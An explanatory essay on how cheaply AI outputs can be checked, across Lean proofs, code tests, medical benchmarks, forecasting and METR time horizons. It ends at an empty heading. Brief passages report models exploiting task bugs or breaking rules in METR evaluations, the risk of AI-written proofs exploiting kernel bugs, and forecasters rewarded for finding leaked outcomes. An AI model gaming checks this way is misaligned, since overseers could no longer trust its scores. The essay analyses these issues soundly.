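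The statement, at least, was short and already familiar to experts. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib. In words, the statement is that every input where the Riemann zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, except −2, −4, −6 and so on. Another clause excludes the input 1, where the function is normally undefined but must have a value in Lean.

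The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several kernels accepted an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

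Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reached the same conclusion by compiling all 175,187 files and running two kernels. The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out hidden gaps, because Lean lists any missing piece of a proof as an extra axiom.

Even a proof this long was cheap for the kernels to check. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one kernel took about 28 minutes on 80 threads and another took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64. The faster run needed around 50 gigabytes of memory. At an illustrative five cents per thread-hour, it would cost about 17 cents, not including the work of compiling the files.

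On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same statements. Rubinstein confirmed it the next day in a five-hour run using six kernels. The original is more than 200 times as long, but a verifier that only passes or fails a proof would give both the same score.

The volunteers used several kernels because a kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces its acceptance to a bug in Lean's kernel. An outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) responded that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had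 caught an error the original kernel missed. De Moura instead emphasized that getting the proof past both kernels had required two separate bugs, and he advised users to keep both kernels up to date.

A better answer to Paulson is a kernel that has itself been proved correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building one, called con-leche, with Claude. A formal proof shows that con-leche can't accept a false theorem, as long as the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof, so an undetected kernel bug is much less of a worry there than it was with Collatz. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious.

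### Running tests on code

Most software has no formal proof, so developers rely on tests. In a repository task, the model gets a copy of a project's source code and a description of a bug or missing feature. The model edits the files, and the verifier then runs tests that the model usually can't see. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the work is done. The rest already passed before the edits, and they show whether the model has broken anything else. As with the Fibonacci function, the reward is typically 1 only if every test passes.

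Suppose a model is asked to fix a calendar program that crashes on 29 February. The model adds a rule that every year divisible by four is a leap year, and the tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 all pass. The program will still be wrong in 2100, which is divisible by four but isn't a leap year.

Running the tests may take seconds or minutes, because the verifier has to start the software and operate it. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes the two test suites for RealWorld, a blogging site that programmers build to compare tools. One suite sends requests to the server and checks the data that comes back, and the other clicks through the site in a real browser. The post defines a RealWorld implementation as any program that passes both. It presents one such program, but calls it only "somewhat" ready for real use.

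Code can pass ordinary tests and still be insecure or hard to maintain. A login page may accept the right password and reject a wrong one, as its tests require, yet let in an attacker who types a fragment of database code into the form. A model can also copy the same forty lines into six files and pass every test, but the next programmer to change those lines will have to find all six copies. Developers can write tests for known types of attack, but it is much harder to test whether a stranger will understand the code next year. These faults can arise without a model deliberately gaming its tests.

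### Using the original program as the check

Rebuilding the source code of old video games avoids the problem of untested inputs. Studios normally sell only a game's machine code, so hobbyists try to reconstruct the readable source code. In the strictest form of this work, they write a candidate for each function, compile it with the compiler the studio used, and compare the result with the original machine code. If every instruction matches, the function will behave like the original on every input.

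The finished game already provides an answer key for every function, so nobody has to write one. The share of matching instructions also gives a graded score, which meets Wei's condition that a verifier should be able to rank imperfect attempts.

A perfect match can still be unpleasant to read. Compilers normally discard comments and variable names, so a function full of names like v1 and v2 can match as well as a carefully written one. The reconstruction also reproduces the original's bugs.

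When a program is rewritten in a different language, the copy can't be matched to the original instruction by instruction, so the two again have to be compared on sample inputs. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. The agents tested each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. The proofs led to 418 bug reports for CPython, including about 55 bugs that could crash it or corrupt its memory. Comparing the copies with the original could not have exposed these bugs, because a faithful copy would have them too.

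### Correct results and understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026), one of the 25, posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major open problems, but argued that solving problems is a tool and a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

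According to Liu (2026), in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, 25 Fields medallists feared that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas grow. A solution to a famous problem has usually brought new ideas, and it can take decades for mathematicians to discuss and simplify them until students can learn them from a textbook. The medallists also said that AI could strengthen real mathematical research.

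Certifying a proof can take much less time than explaining it. Lean's users certified the Riemann proof within a day, but Rubinstein's attempt at a readable guide, written with AI help, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't fully prove. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results Lean has checked, but regards this as essentially an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument himself.

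In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the medallists. Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, as with computer-assisted proofs. It may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces, but Nguyen doesn't think this is necessarily a flaw. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that AI proofs can't lead to understanding, but people still have to do the interpreting, and a reward for passing Lean's check doesn't cover that work.

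A checked result can also be useful before anyone understands its proof. In July, before the declaration, Langley (2026) made this point about software in *We have proof automation now*, arguing that in theory, once the statement is correct, all that matters is that a proof exists. The same is true of some mathematics. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is guaranteed to be right if a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Alpöge's proof covers the form the test needs, so programmers can now rely on that guarantee without understanding any of the 17 million lines.

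## Where checking is expensive: medicine, policy analysis and other slow or disputed outcomes

Most professional work has no automatic checker like Lean's kernel. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists chemistry, healthcare, engineering, law, biology, business and economics as fields to which rule-based checking doesn't naturally extend. This is true of whole jobs in these fields, but each job has parts that a program can check as easily as a sum.

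### Medicine: from exam answers to patients

A typical exam question describes a patient with crushing chest pain, gives the electrocardiogram, and asks which of five arteries is blocked. A program compares the letter the model chose with the answer key. The false-pass rate for blind guesses is 20%, but training works despite these false passes because they are random.

The larger problem is that the question's author has already done much of the doctor's work by choosing which facts to include. A real patient might mention only feeling tired and a bit sick, and the doctor has to think of ordering the electrocardiogram.

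Simulated cases test this part of the work. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* on 22 October, in which the AI system MAI-DxO and human doctors worked through cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that imitate a panel of doctors and debate possible diagnoses.

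On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors who could consult reference materials and 22% for doctors who could not (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). On more typical cases from a dataset of American emergency department visits, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

These cases are easy to check because somebody has already found the diagnosis, which makes them another example of Wei's front-loading. For the journal cases, finding it may have taken a hospital's specialists weeks of tests. The checker only has to compare two diagnoses, which takes a little judgement because different terms, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", can mean the same thing.

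The comparison with doctors is less impressive than it looks because the doctors were generalists. Hospitals usually send such hard cases to specialists or a team, and IT之家 notes that the study didn't test specialists. It also attributes much of the system's improvement to better underlying models. The emergency cases are better evidence about ordinary practice than the journal cases, because journals tend to choose puzzling cases with satisfying answers. A model trained only on journal cases might overestimate the likelihood of rare diseases in patients with common symptoms such as headaches.

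A correct diagnosis is also only part of good care. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft has partnered with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study the system with real patients.

#### Rubrics written by physicians

Many medical questions ask for advice rather than a diagnosis. A parent might write that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and ask what to do. Several differently worded replies could be good, so an answer key is of little use. Physicians can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the reply. A reply might gain points for telling the parent to seek urgent care and for asking whether the baby is feeding, and lose points for suggesting aspirin.

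OpenAI's HealthBench uses this approach. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it has 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, each with its own rubric. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 different criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, following instructions and awareness of context.

Writing the rubrics is expensive, but a model judge can apply them cheaply. Suppose each of the 5,000 rubrics takes $100 of physicians' time, for a total of $500,000. Over the 2,048,000 answers in the moderately large training run described earlier, that comes to about 24 cents per answer, plus about a cent for the model judge. Having a physician read every answer would cost hundreds of times as much. Developers also use rubrics like these as rewards in training.

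A rubric covers only what its author thought of. If a reply contains a dangerous suggestion that the rubric doesn't mention, the reply loses no points for it. Physicians may also disagree about the criteria. HealthBench includes 34 consensus criteria validated by several physicians, which cover critical matters such as when to send someone to emergency care and apply to 3,671 examples. A criterion outside that set may reflect the habits of the physician who wrote it.

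Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. *Medmarks* reports that leading models scored below 32% on a set of 1,000 especially difficult HealthBench conversations. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models had doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. If training rewards only the average, one disastrous answer in a hundred barely changes the reward.

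#### The price of a real outcome

Finding out whether a treatment helps patients usually requires a trial. Insilico Medicine (2026) developed rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The company used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The drug's Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval, should enrol 320 patients and follow their treatment for 52 weeks. The company announced on 9 September 2026 that it had given the first patient a dose, so even that patient's 52 weeks won't end until about September 2027.

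At an illustrative $50,000 per patient, the trial would cost $16 million. A yes-or-no result on whether the drug works would provide at most one bit of information for that money and 320 patient-years of treatment. A trial also provides much more information, including data on side effects and differences between patients, but nobody could run a thousand such trials to train a model. Insilico has nominated 31 drug candidates, and rentosertib is the first to reach Phase 3.

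Each patient's outcome is weak evidence because the patient might have improved or declined without the drug. Researchers therefore give a placebo to some patients at random and compare averages. The earlier Phase 2a trial had 71 patients in four groups, or only about 18 per group. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out 98.4 mL more air on average than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 mL less.

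The placebo figure changed after the first announcement. BioSpace's *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row* reported a placebo loss of 62.3 mL, which made the apparent benefit 161 mL instead of 119 mL, though both reports covered 71 patients. A reward based on the early figure would have overstated the benefit by about a third.

Lung capacity is itself a substitute for what patients want, which is to live longer and feel better. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, so finding out whether a drug prolongs life could take longer than this 52-week trial.

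AI has made it faster to propose drugs, but testing them can still mean following patients for a year. Insilico says it chooses a candidate for further testing in 12 to 18 months, compared with the usual two and a half to four years, and makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules to do so. These laboratory tests give earlier and cheaper feedback than a trial, but they can't replace it, because a molecule that works in cells or animals may still fail in people. When the Phase 2a results appeared in 2025, the drug's developers acknowledged in *AI Meets IPF* that no drug discovered with AI had yet passed clinical testing.

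### A memo on the minimum wage

Medicine has randomised trials, but governments seldom assign economic policies at random, so policy analysts often have to judge a policy's effect without a trial. Suppose an AI system writes a memo for a state that is considering raising its minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour. Different parts of the memo need very different checks.

A checker can look up some of the factual claims in the memo, such as "150,000 workers in the state earn less than $15 an hour". If the figure comes from an official table, a program can retrieve the table and compare the numbers in seconds. A vaguer claim, such as "most small businesses already pay more", takes longer to check because somebody has to decide what counts as a small business and find suitable data.

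The memo may also contain forecasts, such as a 60% chance that the state's restaurants will employ fewer than 99,000 people in December of next year. Checking this forecast is trivial once the official figure comes out, but the wait is more than a year. A single result is also weak evidence about whether 60% was the right probability.

The governor mainly wants to know what the rise would cause, which nobody can observe directly. If the state raises the wage, no one will see what would have happened to the same restaurants at $12. Economists call this the counterfactual, and they usually estimate it by comparing the state with a similar place that didn't raise its wage.

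Suppose restaurant employment falls by 1% after the rise, from 100,000 to 99,000, while a neighbouring state's grows by 1%. If the two states would otherwise have followed the same path, the rise reduced restaurant employment by about 2%, or 2,000 jobs. But if employment in another neighbouring state also fell by 1%, a comparison with that state gives an estimated effect of zero. The data may be accurate in both cases, and later statistics can't settle which state shows what would have happened without the rise.

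Economists disagreed about whether New Jersey's 1992 minimum-wage rise reduced employment. David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants there with others across the border in Pennsylvania and found no loss of jobs. David Neumark and William Wascher later studied payroll records from the two states and found a loss. Card and Krueger replied with government data that again showed little effect. A developer training a model on this question would have had to choose which finding to treat as correct.

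The memo could express its causal claim as a pair of conditional forecasts, such as a 60% chance that employment falls below 99,000 if the wage rises and a 35% chance if it doesn't. Only one of the two will resolve for this state. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. A developer could collect similar pairs for many states and check whichever forecast resolves in each, but even accurate forecasts might not show how the wage affects employment. If states tend to raise wages when business is booming, restaurants will do better after an increase even if the increase itself reduces employment.

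Finally, the memo has to include a recommendation. Even if everyone agreed that the rise would give 150,000 workers up to $3 more an hour and put 2,000 people out of work, reasonable people would still disagree about whether to do it. This is Majumdar's gap δ<sub>u</sub>, and averaging many people's grades would only measure the recommendation's popularity.

If the reward covers only the parts of a policy memo that are easy to check, GRPO still gives every token in the memo the same advantage. A high reward for accurate statistics therefore also reinforces the memo's causal argument, even if the argument is poor. The model might learn to fill memos with correct numbers that don't bear on the decision.

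### Training on forecasts that have already resolved

Forecasts are the part of the memo where developers have made the most progress in turning slow outcomes into rewards. They avoid the wait by using questions about the past. If a model's training data ends in July, the developer can ask it in December what would happen in September and score the forecast immediately, because the outcome is already known.

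Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, supply many such questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) drew its sample from more than 600,000 resolved markets on one site, Polymarket. Developers can also generate questions from old news. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that, after training on these questions, a model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) matched OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b at forecasting.

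#### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

If the event's real probability is q, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

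The first term on the right is zero when p = q, so the best strategy is to report the real probability. With q = 0.7, an honest forecaster averages 0.21, and one who exaggerates to 0.9 averages 0.25. A reward based only on whether the more likely outcome happened would give both the same score.

The second term comes from luck, which skill can't remove. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the related point that a forecast of 0.7 can be well calibrated only in aggregate, because about 30% of such events should not happen. Sampling more answers to the same question doesn't average out this luck. If a 70% event doesn't happen, all eight forecasts in a GRPO group are scored against that same outcome, and the update favours whichever was lowest. Only adding more questions with reasonably independent outcomes will help.

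The GRPO formula causes another problem. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores can push a model away from honest probabilities, because that spread depends on whether the event happened. Suppose a model's forecasts cluster closely around the real probability of 80%. Small differences between the forecasts change the score about four times as much if the event doesn't happen as they do if it happens.

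Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference in scale, so failures count for less than they should. In Ye and colleagues' formula, each outcome's effective probability is proportional to its real probability divided by its spread. Here that gives 0.8/0.4 = 2 for the event happening and 0.2/1.6 = 0.125 for it not happening, so the update pushes the model towards 2/2.125, or about 94%, instead of leaving it at 80%. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing avoids the distortion. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, dividing made the probabilities worse but had little effect on how often the model picked the right outcome.

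#### What the training achieved

An early example is *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved questions. The model scored 0.199 (lower is better) on 1,265 new questions. An ensemble trained on a larger set was significantly more accurate than OpenAI's o1, a much larger model. Prediction-market prices were still clearly more accurate, scoring 0.151.

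Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on a similar number of questions. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models tested, on a scale where answering 50% to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without background research and Mantic's forecasting tools, the gain was only 3 points, which suggests that the reward helps much more when the model has relevant evidence to weigh.

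In more recent systems, models are also trained to gather the evidence. Ye and colleagues trained a model to search a news archive and forecast 1,028 events, each on several dates before the result, which gave 3,965 forecasting tasks. On new questions, its average Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. This score adds up the errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771. Training on several dates worked better than training on one, so a developer can get more training from each slow outcome by asking about it repeatedly.

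In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and let it search the web during training. The run had 33 steps, each with 64 questions and eight attempts per question, so it needed only 16,896 verdicts. On 265 new questions, the trained model scored 0.254 at a cost of about 1.1 cents per question, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 at about 24 cents. Training reduced the small model's calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often events happened, from 0.185 to 0.128.

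Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the trained model and all four commercial models in the comparison. The questions were hard, because Afifi and colleagues chose ones that the market hadn't settled and hid its prices from the models, but the market still scored 0.189. The better calibration is a real improvement, but a lead of 0.002 on 265 questions isn't much evidence of better forecasting.

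Using past questions also creates a new kind of verifier error. If the model finds an article published after the event, it can copy the outcome, and the reward will train it to look for such articles. Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites, remove material with late dates, and use another model to check each search result for hints of the outcome.

These filters also limit the evidence available. In one published attempt, the agent was asked to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The filter rejected several pages, and the agent's notes treated the 2024 election as still to come. The agent gave a probability of 20%, and no meeting took place, so the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04. Scoring forecasts only by outcome can reward badly outdated reasoning, just as scoring maths only by the final answer can reward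 faulty working.

#### How good AI forecasters have become

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared them with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving.

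Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, answers this objection with a live contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. Four of the professionals still individually beat every AI system.

AI systems that can see a market's price have difficulty forecasting better than the price itself. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench's results for 527 forecasters and found none that reliably improved on the market prices they were given.

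Much of the progress in AI forecasting didn't come from rewarding models for accurate forecasts. Mantic's system beat most professional forecasters in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 using general models that hadn't been trained to forecast. The training experiments show that slow, noisy outcomes can provide a useful reward, but they don't show that such rewards explain the rise of AI forecasting.

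### Hurricanes

Predicting a hurricane's path is hard, but forecasters learn within days how accurate they were. During a storm, the US National Hurricane Center normally issues a new forecast every six hours, predicting the storm's position up to five days ahead. Satellites and aircraft then locate the storm. If the forecast put its centre 80 kilometres too far west, everyone can agree on the size and direction of the error.

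This gives much more information than a yes or no. A ten-day storm gets about forty forecasts, each giving its position at several future times. Forecasts of the same storm are closely related, and the world has fewer than a hundred named tropical storms in a typical year, so these alone would be a small training set. But AI weather models can also learn from decades of archived weather across the planet, using each hour to check a forecast made from the hours before it. By 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast model was predicting storm tracks more accurately than a leading physics-based model.

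Forecasts of a minimum wage's effects are harder to check than hurricane forecasts. The state rarely changes the minimum wage, the effects take years to emerge, and employers may change their plans after reading the forecast, whereas a forecast doesn't affect a hurricane.

Decisions about hurricanes are harder to check. Suppose a mayor evacuates a city because the forecast gives a 30% chance of a direct hit, and the storm turns away. The forecast may have been good and the decision sensible, but the evacuation still cost people money and perhaps injured some of them. As with the minimum-wage memo, anyone judging the decision has to estimate what would have happened in other circumstances and decide how much disruption is worth accepting to prevent a death.

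### The costs side by side

The table compares one check in each domain covered so far. All prices are rough estimates and exclude the cost of building the verifier unless noted. Delays marked "est." are also estimates. The prices for past forecasts and hurricanes are low because somebody else has already paid to observe the outcome.

| Work to check | Price per check (estimate) | Delay | Expertise for each check | Typical error | Disagreement about what is good |
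|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem with a known answer | Under $0.0001 | Under a second | None | Accepts faulty working | Almost none |
| Formal proof in Lean | Under a cent for most; about 17 cents for the Riemann proof | Usually seconds; minutes for the Riemann proof | None for the proof; high for a new statement | Statement differs from the intended theorem | Little about validity; more about its value |
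| Code with tests | Under 2 cents | Seconds to minutes | None | Misses untested inputs and poor design | Little about the tests; more about design |
| Source code rebuilt to match an old game | Under a cent | Seconds (est.) | None | Accepts unreadable code | Little |
| Task on a copied website or application | Under a cent | Seconds to minutes (est.) | None | Rule misses part of the instruction | Little |
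| Explanation graded by readers | $1–5 | Minutes (est.) | Low | Favours style or length | Considerable |
| Medical exam question | Under $0.0001 | Under a second | None | Accepts lucky guesses | Little |
| Simulated diagnosis | 1–50 cents | Seconds to minutes (est.) | Little once the diagnosis is known | Ignores treatment and what happens to the patient | Little for cases with a confirmed diagnosis |
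| Health advice graded by a rubric | About 25 cents, including a share of the physicians' time | Seconds (est.) | None if a model grades; high to write the rubric | Misses harms not on the list | Moderate |
| Drug tested in a Phase 3 trial | About $16 million | 52 weeks per patient, plus recruitment | Very high | Chance, and measures that stand in for health | Moderate |
| Forecast of a past event | Under $0.0001 | Under a second | None | Luck and leaked outcomes | Little |
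| Forecast of a future event | Under $0.0001 | Days to years | None | Luck | Little |
| Hurricane track | Under $0.0001 | Up to five days | Low | Small errors in locating the storm | Almost none |
| Causal effect of a minimum-wage rise | $50,000 or more for a study | Years (est.) | High | Unsuitable comparison | High |
| Recommendation on the minimum wage | $1–50 for one person's opinion | Minutes (est.) | Varies | Treats popularity as correctness | High, even when the facts are agreed |

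## Whether ability has grown fastest where checking is cheap

If verifier's law is right, AI should have improved faster at tested code and formal proofs than at policy memos and treatment plans. Testing this requires a measure of ability that is roughly comparable across fields, because a ten-point gain on a coding test may not be the same size as one on an essay test. The most widely used candidate is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025.

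### How METR estimates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one expert needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

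P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here P is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and β = 1, the agent would succeed on 50% of 40-hour tasks, 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be 10 hours. The agent may finish much sooner than these task lengths suggest, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

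METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's data, put the pace at about tenfold a year by early 2026. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That rate amounts to about tenfold growth in a year, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared.

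The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. But if METR's human times were all off by as much as two experts typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how METR handled attempts in which the model had exploited bugs or broken a task's rules.

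The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the same holds in other fields, one where AI has just passed the 3-minute mark may seem to improve faster than one where it has reached 30 minutes, however much effort checking takes in each.

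A bigger problem for testing verifier's law is that METR chose its original tasks so that a computer could score them. The trend therefore covers work that is easy to check, and can't show whether AI has improved more slowly at other work.

### Work that needs judgement

The November update also includes tasks that can't be scored quickly and automatically. In one, models design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers score the designs. In another, models score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people.

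Accounts of the first test disagree. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar. Perhaps an evaluation could be rated competent without being one METR would use. That would reconcile the article's two statements with each other, but not with Faisal's.

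METR (2026) saw a similar contrast when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model completed some software tasks that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but limited the claim to "verifiable tasks".

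These results fit verifier's law, but the law is about how quickly models improve, and most of the results describe how good models are now. People may find evaluation design harder than coding, in which case models would lag at it even if both abilities grew at the same rate. The one comparison over time, from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year, suggests fairly rapid progress, but nobody can convert it into a doubling time because the labels don't show how far apart the levels are.

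Once experts have rated a set of philosophical arguments, a program can check a model's ratings against theirs in a fraction of a second, just as it checks exam answers against a key. But developers don't have many expert ratings, or any independent way to show that the experts are right.

### METR's comparisons from 2025

In an earlier study, from July 2025, METR looked beyond its own software tasks and compared time horizons across fields including science questions, competition mathematics, operating a computer and driving. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, though self-driving improved more slowly. The starting points were very different, with horizons for operating a computer through its screen 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning.

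Nearly all of these tests had answer keys or automatic scoring, so the study compared different subjects, not cheap checks with expensive ones. It therefore offers little evidence against the idea that cheap checks determine the rate of progress. It mainly shows that AI can be far worse at one automatically scored task than at another.

The other study, from August 2025, compared two ways of checking the same work. METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but when people examined the code as a whole, none of it was ready to use without further work. Common faults included missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality.

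By March 2026 the gap was smaller, though on different tasks. METR looked at changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repository tasks, and found that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of those that passed the tests. The two results aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that the qualities of code that tests don't measure have stopped improving.

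### OpenAI's record of its own research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how well AI agents did the tasks that the company's researchers gave them. In October 2026 the agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing serving code, the software that runs a finished model and sends its answers to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) describes the serving tasks as complex.

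Ease of checking doesn't explain this difference well. Code that serves models is fairly easy to test in important respects. A developer can send it a thousand requests, compare its answers with the old version's, and measure how quickly they arrive. Monitoring is harder to score. If an agent lets a training run continue after an odd jump in the error rate, researchers may need days to find out whether that was the right decision. A simple version of verifier's law would therefore predict more success on serving code than on monitoring.

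There are more ordinary explanations. Monitoring often means reading charts and restarting a crashed job, whereas serving code may have to coordinate hundreds of processors without wasting time or memory. Some faults in serving code appear only under heavy traffic, so a thorough check could tie up expensive machines that can't be copied a thousand times for practice. Little public code exists for systems that large. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, the figures can't isolate the effect of checking.

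The figures are also much lower than METR's horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% time horizons for OpenAI's and Google's internal work with a METR-style horizon converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the leading models on 1 September, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

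Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can score them, while real work is messier. That is probably part of the explanation. But real tasks also come with vague instructions and years of unwritten context, and some may be impossible. If one task in five were impossible, even an agent that completed all the others would only just reach 80%, so its 80% horizon could be very short. A 50% horizon would be less affected.

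OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% allows a rough comparison at lower success rates. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grew by a factor of 2.85 in seven months. In METR's formula with β = 1, the horizon would have grown by the same factor, doubling about every 4.6 months, which is somewhat slower than every 3.6 months. This estimate depends on the assumed value of β and on the tasks being about as hard in October as in March. Researchers may well have handed over harder work as the agents improved.

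### Freelance projects graded by people

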